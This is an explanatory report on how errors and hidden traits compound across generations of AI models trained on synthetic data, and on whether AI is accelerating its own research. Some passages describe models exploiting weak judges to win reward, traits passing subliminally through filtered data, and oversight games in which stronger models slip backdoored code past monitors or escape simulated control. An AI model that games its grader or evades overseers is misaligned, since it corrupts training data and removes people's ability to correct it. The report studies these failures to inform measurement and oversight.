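An experiment to measure G would start with two copies of the same model. The developer would add known, harmless errors to the training of only one copy. These could be wrong opening years for invented bridges, an odd but safe way of naming variables in programs, or a habit of mentioning goblins. The grader should be able to recognise some of the errors but not others.

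Each copy then goes through the normal pipeline separately. It generates data, the usual grader filters the data, auditors inspect a sample without knowing which copy wrote it, and a successor trains on what is left. The mix of real data, the amount of training and all other settings are the same for both copies. If developers normally replace the grader with a newer model, each copy's pipeline needs its own new grader, because a shared one could hide errors passed on through the grader.

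After each generation, the developer tests both lines on the same questions, with a fixed checker that played no part in the filtering. For each error class,

G = (planted line − clean line, next generation) / (planted line − clean line, this generation)

Errors that would have happened anyway cancel out, and so do the effects of a larger model or better web data, as long as both lines get the same changes.

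Planted errors also make the counting easier. Suppose the planted model gives the wrong years for 30% of the invented bridges, and the clean model never gives those years. If G is close to 1, the earlier formula still applies, with 0.30 in place of 0.02. About 7,200 answers from each planted model would then be enough to estimate G to within 5%. If the developer instead planted ordinary mistakes that raised a 2% error rate to 3%, the same precision would take about 1.5 million answers from every model. A program can also recognise a planted year, so people don't have to check each answer.

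Each of these 7,200 answers should be about a different bridge. Answers about the same bridge tend to be right or wrong together, so 72 questions about each of 100 bridges would give much less information. Planting thousands of wrong dates is easy, but thousands of independent coding habits would be hard to invent, so estimates for habits will be less precise.

The experiment should cover at least three generations after the planting. An average over several error classes can fall at first and then rise, as in the earlier example with classes A and B. The first step may also be unusual because the planted errors come from the developer, while later ones come from a model's own output. Three generations would also allow a check against the theory of Khelifa and colleagues, which implies that with 20% fresh data and nothing else acting on errors, 0.8³, or about 51%, of a planted error would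 remain. If 80% of the planted difference remained instead, the gain would be about 0.93 per generation, and the combined effect of the grader, the audits and the transmission factor would be to multiply errors by about 1.16 per generation.

One planted line is enough to measure how each class reproduces itself only if the classes don't affect each other. To find out whether, for example, a style habit causes mathematical mistakes, the developer needs a separate planted line for each class. Three classes would take three planted lines and a clean one, which together give all nine entries of the matrix.

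For errors about facts, a cheaper design needs only one line of models. The developer invents several thousand bridges, adds an article with the right year for each to the real data, and plants wrong years for a random half of them. The other half serve as the comparison within the same model. This wouldn't work for an error that spreads widely, because a new tendency to confuse years could affect both halves and cancel out of the comparison.

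*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a way to track how a trait spreads during training. The method samples completions from one saved version of a model and calculates how likely the next version is to write each of them. It then predicts the new average level of the trait by giving more weight to completions that have become more likely. For example, if 2% of completions contain an error and training makes exactly those 1.5 times as likely, the error rate rises to 3%. The paper calls this part of the change "selection". A second part covers changes in how strongly the same completion shows the trait. For a wrong date this part is zero, because the date is wrong under both versions. The method could show a developer at which point in training a planted error became more common. It can't show whether an error came from the previous model, so it would complement the two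 lines.

### Improvement per unit of compute

Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, proposed a simpler measurement. A developer takes a starting model and a fixed set of tests, sets a compute budget, such as a billion tokens of self-play, and lets the model generate, grade and learn until the budget runs out. The change in the test score divided by the compute is the self-improvement rate:

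κ̂ = (score after − score before) / compute

This finite-difference protocol takes few resources to run and is sensibly designed. The tests stay the same, the budget is fixed in advance, and Chojecki wants the rate to be positive on all kinds of tasks, not just mathematics. But the protocol has no comparison line, so it measures whether the model improved, not whether its errors multiply.

In the earlier pipeline with a gain of 0.6 and an error floor of 5%, κ̂ is positive for a model that starts with an error rate of 10% and negative for one that starts at 1%, although the gain is the same. The rate also depends on the budget. In the same pipeline, a model that starts at 10% improves by 2 points over one generation, but by 3.2 points over two, an average of 1.6 points per generation.

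Chojecki also expects the rate to change over time. In his model, the grader's scores become a worse guide to real quality as training exploits them, and further improvement requires new human data or a better grader. A positive rate over a billion tokens therefore doesn't guarantee a positive rate over the next billion. The protocol would measure G if researchers ran it on both a planted copy and a clean copy and compared the two copies' errors at the end.

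His paper also contains a useful measure for work that isn't simply right or wrong. It is the share of outputs that the model's own grader ranks near the top and the independent tests rank near the bottom, which he calls "AI slop". If "near" means the top and bottom 10% and the two rankings are unrelated, the share is 1%. A higher share would mean that the grader tends to rank bad work highly.

### Chains of small models

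The study closest to the planted-error experiment is *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which extended the owl study to ten generations. The researchers started with three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had fine-tuned to prefer owls. In each generation, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on number sequences from the previous generation's model, after a filter had removed every answer that contained words.

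| Model | Answers that mention owls |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0 of 300 |
| Three owl-trained models | 100% |
| Generation 1 | 55.6% |
| Generation 10 | 21.1% |

Because the original model never mentioned owls, the owl rate equals the difference between a line of models with the planted trait and a clean one. The first step kept 56% of the trait. After that, each generation kept on average 86% of the previous one's rate up to generation five, and 93% from then on. These figures are the nearest thing to a measured error gain over many generations. All are below 1, so the trait shrank, but it shrank more slowly in later generations. Vo and colleagues can't tell whether it will eventually disappear or level off.

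The figures are rough, since each model answered only 20 test questions, three times each. For one of the three lines, the 95% interval for the owl rate in generation ten runs from 7% to 35%. The researchers also chose two of the three starting models because a large share of their number sequences passed the filter. Eight owl-trained models that differed only in their random seed all mentioned owls in every answer, yet the share of their sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In a line whose first model answered mostly in words, too little data passed the filter to transmit the trait to later models. A developer who planted errors in a single copy could therefore get a very unrepresentative result, and would need several pairs.

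The study also found that measuring errors only in a model's answers can miss them. All the models had trained with Qwen's standard system prompt, the hidden instruction that precedes a conversation. When the researchers removed it, the generation-ten models never mentioned owls, so the gain would have seemed to be zero. But the models' internal activity was still shifted in the direction that owl training had produced. When the researchers added a generation-ten model's shift to the original model, the original model mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers, even without the system prompt. A test of planted errors should therefore include the conditions under which the models trained.

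König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured a single step, which is closer to the transmission factor k. They pushed two models towards unwanted behaviour by altering their internal activity, trained other models on their harmless outputs, and tested how much of the behaviour the newly trained models picked up. The transfer ratio reached 0.61 for Qwen2.5. For Llama-2, the ratios were 0.25 and 0.32 once the push passed a sharp threshold. If planted errors behave like this, a test with a small dose could miss the transmission, so a developer should try several doses.

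Some chains amplify a trait. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, and retrained them repeatedly on their own output. They counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points out of 100 above the starting model's. This happened in only 12 of 270 runs when the models wrote free-form documents and each round started again from the original model. In conversations, amplification was similarly rare and usually made the text less coherent; the most optimistic model ended up writing almost nothing but lucky emojis.

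The result changed when the researchers kept training the same model and rewarded it for preferring its latest answers to those of the original model. Optimism and a mystical, effusive tone then grew reliably, and in some runs became extreme. The growth mostly disappeared when each round started again from the original model. Roe and colleagues compare each model with the seeded model at the start of its own run, not with an otherwise identical unseeded model, so their scores can't separate inherited growth from a steady push by the training method. Still, the contrast suggests that a pipeline's gain may depend heavily on whether developers restart from the original model or continue training the same one.

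### From small models to production

A planted line and a clean line take six training runs over three generations, and four lines take twelve, without any repeats. At the scale of a flagship model, each run could cost as much as a release. A developer could also easily change the pipeline before three generations were finished, since Anthropic's four releases from July to November came three to seven weeks apart. It is more realistic to repeat only the last stages of training on a large model, or to run the whole pipeline on small ones.

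Experiments with small models have their own distortions. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a ten-generation chain using OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model. Each generation started from the same pretrained weights and trained on 4,000 short passages from the previous one. The paper identifies those weights as a likely source of information that bypasses the chain. In effect, every generation learns from human text again through the pretrained weights, even if its new training data are entirely synthetic. The owl chains have the same feature. A pipeline that pretrains each model from scratch on a growing share of synthetic text has no such fixed starting point, so these experiments could underestimate its gain.

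However, a production pipeline that updates the whole model might transmit hidden traits less well than the owl chains did. Vo and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, and they cite earlier work in which hidden traits stopped passing on when researchers updated the whole model. When Vo and colleagues gave the owl models more trainable parameters, the models wrote about owls in most of their number sequences, and the filter removed so many of these sequences that almost none of the trait reached the next generation.

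Small changes can also reverse the outcome. In one of Roe and colleagues' settings, the trait grew with 24 starting examples but faded almost to nothing by the sixth round with 26. With 250 or 1,000 synthetic examples per round, the mystical tone changed little. Production pipelines use vastly more data, which may make them steadier but also puts them far outside the range anyone has tested.

Measuring the gain in models of several sizes would help more than one careful experiment on the smallest model. If the gain for a class of errors were 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in models of 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters, a developer would have reason to test a larger model before relying on its gain being below 1. If the gain were 0.6 in all three, extrapolating to larger models would be better justified, provided that the experiments used the same type of grader and rule for restarting as the real pipeline.

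An experiment inside one company would still miss errors that leave the company and later return to its training data. A planted date could appear in text that customers publish, enter a competitor's training data, and return through the web or through a model that the company uses as a generator. Keeping models trained on planted errors private is the responsible choice, but it prevents the experiment from measuring errors that return this way. Errors could multiply between two companies even if each measures a gain well below 1, as they can between two error classes that feed each other.

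## In which direction is the gain likely to move?

The error gain will probably fall for work that a program can check, such as code and formal proofs. It could rise for hard questions that neither programs nor people can check easily. If we ignore audits, the gain is

G = k(1 − r)f/t

Suppose k stays at 1.5 and a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens of human text and 10 trillion of synthetic text, so the real share, r, is 0.5. With an f/t of 0.8, the gain is 0.60. A few years later, the developer has the same 10 trillion tokens of human text but trains on 50 trillion in total, so r is 0.2. A better grader has lowered f/t to 0.6, but the gain has still risen to 0.72. To keep the gain at 0.60, f/t would have to fall to 0.5.

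| Real share | G if f/t = 0.8 | G if f/t = 0.6 | G if f/t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

At a gain of 0.72 the pipeline is still subcritical, but if the number of new errors per generation stays the same, its error floor, b/(1 − G), is 43% higher than at 0.60.

### The supply of human text

In a forecast that researchers still cite, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public human text, and that developers will be training on all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continue. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, gives a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) had earlier predicted in *Will we run out of ML data?* that high-quality text would run out before 2026, which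 was too pessimistic, or at least too early.

Running out of text means that the supply stops keeping up with demand. The existing text remains available, and developers can still raise its share of training by repeating it.

Old text is also valuable because no language model can have written it. According to 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese business article from July 2026, AI companies are buying old books in orders of 1,000 to a million copies. Old books can hold down errors about the subjects they cover. But a book from 1990 can't correct a mistake about an event in 2025, so r may be close to zero for errors about recent events.

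There is little good evidence on how fast the synthetic share is growing. Infobae's *Elon Musk advierte sobre el límite de datos disponibles* (2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy Gartner that 60% of the data in AI and analytics projects in 2024 was synthetic. That figure covers many kinds of project besides language models, so it is weak evidence about the value of r in a large pipeline.

A larger synthetic share also matters less if models mostly reword human documents. If the source documents determine half of the synthetic content, the gain in the later version of the example falls from 0.72 to 0.36 for errors that the source can prevent.

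### Model-written text on the web

Some text that developers count as human comes from models. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive often used for training data. They ran AI detectors on the pages and corrected the results for false alarms and missed AI text. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

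Other estimates range from 10% to 50%. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran one detector on English pages from the same archive for the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) looked at newly published websites in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. They drew 33 monthly samples from the Internet Archive, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. The marketing firm Graphite, in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, averaged the results of three detectors on 55,400 articles.

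| Study | What it counted | Date | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, any language | August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages published since ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | Over a third |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites | Mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | About 50% |

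The share of AI text is higher among new pages because much of the web is older than ChatGPT. The gap between 24% and 10% is harder to explain, since both studies used Common Crawl and the same main detector. Pew reported the share of pages the detector flagged, without correcting for the detector's errors. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. They found more AI text in English than in other languages, so the difference in languages would make the gap larger.

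Graphite found that the AI-generated share of new articles has been flat since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found faster growth across all pages. Both can be right, because even if models write half of all new articles every year, their share of all articles keeps rising towards one half as new ones accumulate. Faster growth could also come from other kinds of page, such as shop listings, which Graphite didn't count. Forecasts in this area deserve caution. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) recalls a 2022 Europol report that put the AI-generated share of online content at 90% by 2026.

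To see what this could do to the gain, take the first version of the example, with a gain of 0.60. If models wrote 24% of its supposedly human half, that text makes up 12% of the training set. It hasn't passed the developer's grader, so its f/t is 1, and the gain becomes

1.5 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 1) = 0.78

This is probably too high for most errors. It treats other companies' models as if they made exactly the same mistakes as the developer's own, and it counts a page as synthetic even if a person wrote it and a model only fixed the grammar.

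Developers can also choose which pages to train on. The share of AI text was 11.6% on the sites that other important sites link to most, and 27.5% on the least connected ones. With a share of 11.6%, the gain in the example would be about 0.69. But the best-connected group holds only 2.7% of pages, so a developer who relied on it would leave out most of the web, including most of what people have written about small-town bridges.

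Another reply is that AI text may not be less accurate than the text it replaces. Marginal Revolution's *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026) quotes the abstract of a study by Dolezal and colleagues, which reports less variety in meaning but no statistically significant evidence of lower factual accuracy. That is reassuring about the average page, but it doesn't show that the remaining errors are independent of those in the next model. Real data is useful against inherited errors because its own errors are independent of the model's.

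### Better checks against harder mistakes

The strongest argument for a falling gain is that developers can turn more tasks into ones a program can check. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compared grading by a model with grading by a program on mathematics problems. When a weaker model judged the answers, the accuracy of the model being trained peaked at 72.6%, then fell as that model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. When a program compared the final answers with reference answers, accuracy peaked at 77.3%.

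Adding checkable tasks lowers the average gain but doesn't change the gain for error classes that those tasks don't cover. For those classes, developers need better model graders, and the graders have to improve as the models they grade improve.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models grade one another's answers and found that stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch. On mathematics problems, a Qwen grader with 72 billion parameters rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a small Llama model, but only 17% of those from a stronger Qwen model. So f, the share of wrong answers accepted, rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Since t cannot exceed 1, f/t was then at least 0.83. With k = 1.5 and 20% real data, that gives a gain of at least about 1.

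The second pair of models may share some mistakes because both belong to the Qwen family. But the pattern held for nearly all graders and in all three subject areas. Weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy to spot, whereas a strong model that misses a case early tends to build a consistent argument on the error. A stronger model also makes fewer mistakes, so its error rate can fall while the gain for the remaining errors rises.

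A bigger grader helps more on problems of medium difficulty than on hard ones. Zhou and colleagues found that graders' accuracy on medium problems rose steadily as they got better at solving problems themselves. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Spending more on grading may therefore lower the gain least on hard problems, where models are still learning the most.

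### Training that finds the grader's mistakes

A fixed grader's judgments can also become less reliable during a single training run. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics problems, with other models as judges. The judges stayed fixed and saw no reference answers.

The best judge, with 7 billion parameters, accepted 16–22% of wrong answers at the start and 47–54% later in the run. The other judges ended up accepting 76–99%. In one case the best judge accepted a solution that was correct up to its last line, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31. Wang had set the judges to accept 80% of correct answers at the start, so the best judge's f/t began between 0.20 and 0.27. It ended at 0.47 or more, even assuming the judge accepted every correct answer by then. A developer who measured f/t only before training would underestimate the gain.

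The models' accuracy on separate test problems didn't measurably improve with any judge, and fell with the weaker ones. With true labels as the reward, the larger of the two models improved by about five points. These are very small models and short runs, but Kenton and colleagues saw the same kind of decline with a much more capable one. (The falling label accuracy in R-Zero is weaker evidence, because the questions also got harder.)

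More computation can slow the exploitation of the judge. When Kenton and colleagues had a second copy of the model criticise each answer before the judge decided, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, which closes about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer checker. A weaker judge was exploited faster, but another round of debate made up for this.

The method needed a word limit, because without one the critic learned to win almost every time by writing very long critiques. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which tested debate on code and logic problems without training the models, found two further conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. When both conditions held, a single critique gave most of the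 benefit, so this kind of checking need not take much computation.

### Oversight across a gap in ability

Kenton and colleagues describe having each model graded by its predecessor as a natural way for AI development to proceed. The grader would then usually be weaker than the model it grades, and it may also share that model's mistakes. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how the chance of successful oversight changes with the size of this capability gap in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*.

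The researchers had models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent. In Mafia, five villagers look for a hidden killer. In Debate, a judge tries to find the right answer after hearing both sides. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for malicious code in a program, and in Wargames it tries to keep a simulated AI from escaping. They measured ability in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage should win about 10 games in 11.

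They then calculated the chance of success when a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees a stronger one in turn, until the chain reaches the target. For a target 400 points above the first overseer, with the best number of steps, the results were:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

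Debate looks best, but a judge would be right half the time by guessing. How quickly each side improves may be more informative than these figures. In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. If that pattern continued, a judge always one generation behind the debaters could become more reliable over time. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from extra ability than overseers did, mainly because more capable attackers more often wrote a backdoor that worked.

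These numbers don't translate directly into f because the opponents had instructions to deceive, whereas most errors in training data are accidental. The games are also much simpler than real oversight.

Later work disagrees about whether the gap itself matters most. Kenton and colleagues found that the same model exploited a weaker judge sooner. But in both of Wang's comparisons, the judge with the larger advantage over its model was exploited sooner. The judge's own accuracy predicted how badly it was eventually fooled better than its advantage did. With only 12 combinations of model and judge, Wang couldn't separate the two explanations statistically. If the judge's accuracy matters most, developers can lower the gain by improving judges even while the models they grade improve.

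### Work that auditors cannot judge alone

Human auditors don't improve with each generation of models, so the gap between the two is likely to widen. But models can also help auditors by pointing them to suspicious items or explaining what might be wrong. Epoch AI's AI-assisted review of FrontierMath, for example, found many errors that mathematicians had missed.

The way a model helps people judge a claim makes a large difference to their accuracy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people to choose between a true and a false statement about technical subjects they knew little about. About half of the participants started with a mistaken belief. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one answer, accuracy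 did not improve, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. An auditor who relies on one model's explanation is in much the same position as the people who read a single argument.

If these people decided which of the two statements entered a training set, f/t would be 1.42 before the debate and 0.74 after it. With weighted voting among several people, accuracy reached 65.3%, which gives an f/t of 0.53. This is an improvement, but graders that keep errors close to zero do far better.

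Weaker AI judges mostly gained nothing from the same debates. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 and fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall was not statistically significant. So developers who replace human auditors with models on such questions can't assume debate will help the models as much as it helps people.

### Gain per generation and growth per year

The error gain is measured per generation, but the harm from errors builds up over months and years. The table starts with 100 additional errors and shows how many remain after one year.

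| Generations per year | G = 0.8 | G = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 120 |
| 2 | 64 | 144 |
| 4 | 41 | 207 |
| 12 | 7 | 892 |

Shorter generations make errors shrink faster if the gain is below 1 and grow faster if it is above 1. Errors can therefore grow faster in a pipeline with a lower gain. With a gain of 1.1 and monthly generations, errors triple in a year, while with a gain of 1.5 and yearly generations, they grow by half.

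Correction often takes a fixed amount of time, however short the generations are. Suppose people need six months to find a shared mistake and repair the grader. If the gain is 1.2 per generation, the mistake becomes 1.2 times as common in that time with two generations a year, and three times as common with twelve.

Shorter generations can also raise the error rate by leaving less human work for each one. If people write a fixed amount of new text per year, each of four generations in that year gets a quarter of it. In the earlier averaging model, where fresh human items are a small share of the data and nothing else corrects errors, the long-run squared error would be four times as large as with one generation per year. Developers can avoid part of this increase by keeping old data. They can also use automated checks for some of the auditors' work, but only for errors that those checks can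 recognise.

Engels and colleagues make a similar calculation for irreversible failures, such as permanently losing control of a model. If each round of oversight has a 5% chance of such a failure, the chance of avoiding one altogether falls to 50% after about 13.5 rounds. That takes almost seven years with two rounds a year, or a little over one year with monthly rounds.

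## Would a low error gain make capability growth feed on itself?

A low error gain would help because it protects the improvements researchers find, but it isn't enough. Capability growth feeds on itself only if each improvement in AI's ability to do AI research leads to another at least as large.

### A reproduction number for improvements

Burtsev describes this process with three quantities. The research gain, a, is how much a small rise in AI capability would increase the productivity of later AI research if nothing got in the way. The surviving share, χ (chi), is the part of this gain that makes it through review, testing and training into the next system. The hardening rate, σ (sigma), is how fast research gets less productive as capability rises. The capability reproduction number is

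R_AI = χa/σ

(This a is unrelated to the audit share in the error-gain formula.) The effect of an extra improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if R_AI is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The surviving share, χ, doesn't measure how independently the AI works. A process with many human reviewers can have a high χ if they are quick, and a fully automatic one can have a low χ if most of its results fail later tests.

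In what Burtsev calls the weak supercritical scenario, a is 3, and capability, x, runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of current methods. The other two quantities change along the way:

χ = 1/(1 + e^(−10x))

σ = 2/(1 − x)

The 10 sets how steeply the surviving share rises. Burtsev writes it as k, but it is unrelated to the transmission factor. The 2, written β, sets how quickly research gets harder.

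At the start, raising x by 0.01 would make research about 3% more productive, but only half of that gain, about 1.5%, would remain. The same step would also make research about 2% less productive because the easiest ideas would be gone. R_AI is therefore 1.5/2, or 0.75.

| Capability x | Surviving share χ | Hardening σ | R_AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 2.5 | about 1.06 |
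| 0.5 | 0.99 | 4.0 | about 0.75 |

R_AI rises at first because more of each gain survives. It then falls because χ can't go above 1, while research keeps getting harder. R_AI is above 1 only between about x = 0.11 and x = 0.30, a period that lasts nearly five years in this scenario.

A company could pass through the whole supercritical period without noticing it. If we leave out the half-year delay that Burtsev assumes between an improvement and its effect on research, the pace of progress rises from 97.5% to 99.3% of its starting value during that period, then declines again.

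### Five scenarios

Burtsev varied only the research gain and calculated when capability would reach x = 0.5 and x = 0.8. The first threshold stands for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or broad competence across important tasks, and the second for superintelligence, which performs far better on the same tasks.

| Scenario | a | Highest R_AI | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
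| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| Weak supercritical | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Burtsev chose the baseline so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, roughly in line with expert surveys, and states that no direct empirical estimates constrain the research gain, the hardening or the steepness. The table's results are therefore not forecasts, but comparing its rows is still useful. In the smooth scaling scenario, R_AI never gets near 1, yet superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier than without feedback. The interval between the two thresholds shrinks from 72 years in the first row to less than half a year in the last.

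Going slightly above 1 therefore matters less than the word "supercritical" suggests, and AI can contribute substantially to its own development even below 1.

### Why fast progress can be subcritical

More researchers and more computing power make research faster without changing a, χ or σ. Doubling the baseline pace would roughly halve all the times in the table and leave R_AI unchanged.

Progress can even accelerate because of AI while R_AI is below 1. Suppose that over some period the loss of easy ideas halves research productivity, growth in staff and computing power doubles it, and better AI multiplies it by 1.9. The pace is then

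0.5 × 2 × 1.9 = 1.9

times what it was. Progress has nearly doubled in speed, and without better AI the pace wouldn't have changed at all. But if staff and computing power had stayed the same, the pace would have fallen to 0.95. R_AI over this period is ln 1.9 / ln 2, or about 0.93. To estimate it, a company needs to know how much harder research has become, as well as how much AI speeds it up.

The delay also limits how quickly a supercritical process can become noticeable. However much research a company does, the effect of an extra improvement can grow by at most a factor of R_AI per development cycle. At an R_AI of 1.06, the effect would take at least 12 cycles to double.

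A single company's figure can also be misleading, because improvements spread between companies through publications, shared software and staff who change jobs. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three developers each have a figure below 1, but they share so many improvements that their combined figure is above 1. They do 20% less research than three more secretive laboratories, yet get from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years instead of 6.1.

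### The economists' threshold

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) independently reached a similar condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when AI progress would reach "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI would be enough to accelerate it without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power.

Their feedback loop runs through algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a model needs half as much training compute to reach the same capability. More efficient algorithms produce more capable models, and these help find still better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of three responses:

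- the percentage rise in algorithmic efficiency for each 1% rise in research effort
- the proportional rise in research effort from one more unit of AI capability
- the units of capability gained from a given proportional rise in algorithmic efficiency

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year, which gives a value of 1 for the first response. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale. Models gain about 6.5 points whenever compute rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. So for capability growth to feed on itself, the second response has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point.

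The paper then roughly estimates the actual value. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, before studies had clearly shown that AI helped engineers. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening.

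The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as the paper points out, and it concerns people's output, which is only one part of research. Both problems make the loop look stronger than it is. But an average since February 2025 hides any recent rise.

The result also depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. The threefold figure covers only pretraining, but the paper also lists a 2026 estimate of tenfold progress a year for the whole process of building a model. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the first response becomes 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the paper's 9%. The calculation shows which quantities matter, but its inputs are too uncertain to tell which side of the threshold AI development is on. In a METR note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and write that they can't rule out a substantial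 acceleration.

Even a strong feedback loop can weaken if AI improves only part of the process. Suppose two steps in training a model each use half of the computing power, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total computing power needed falls to 55% of what it was. Even if that step then needed no computing power at all, the total would fall only to 50%. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations growth spurts, and think they are likely because AI helps most with steps whose results are easy to check.

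They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones, so models could improve quickly at coding and mathematics but slowly at work that is hard to check.

### What Anthropic reports about itself

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which has published more than other companies about its use of AI in research. Its *When AI builds itself* states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Its engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic adds that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

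The fourfold estimate in the economists' calculation comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic employees. Anthropic expects the true effect was somewhat lower.

Two of Anthropic's tests are more informative about research itself. In one, Claude-powered agents worked on how to supervise a strong model with a weaker one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. In Burtsev's terms, the research gain on a small test problem was large, but the surviving share was low.

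In the other test, Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had chosen an unhelpful next step. A Claude model that could see how the session ended judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. This selection of moments favours the AI. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

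In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development is automated. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. The index is self-reported, and because it measures how the company divides up its work, the 26% figure isn't necessarily Claude's share of the progress.

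### METR's outside check

METR published its study of Anthropic on 5 November 2026, after its researchers had spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

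METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, a figure METR considers very uncertain. But if training compute kept growing at its old rate, that growth may have partly offset research getting harder, as in the earlier example with a pace of 1.9. The study therefore supports the claim that AI is speeding up research, but it doesn't show that R_AI is above 1.

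Estimates of the speed-up have risen quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Opus 5.5 about six weeks earlier, and about 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. From the released models alone, one could still argue that the rate of progress hadn't changed apart from a single jump, so outsiders who rely on public benchmarks may notice an acceleration several months late.

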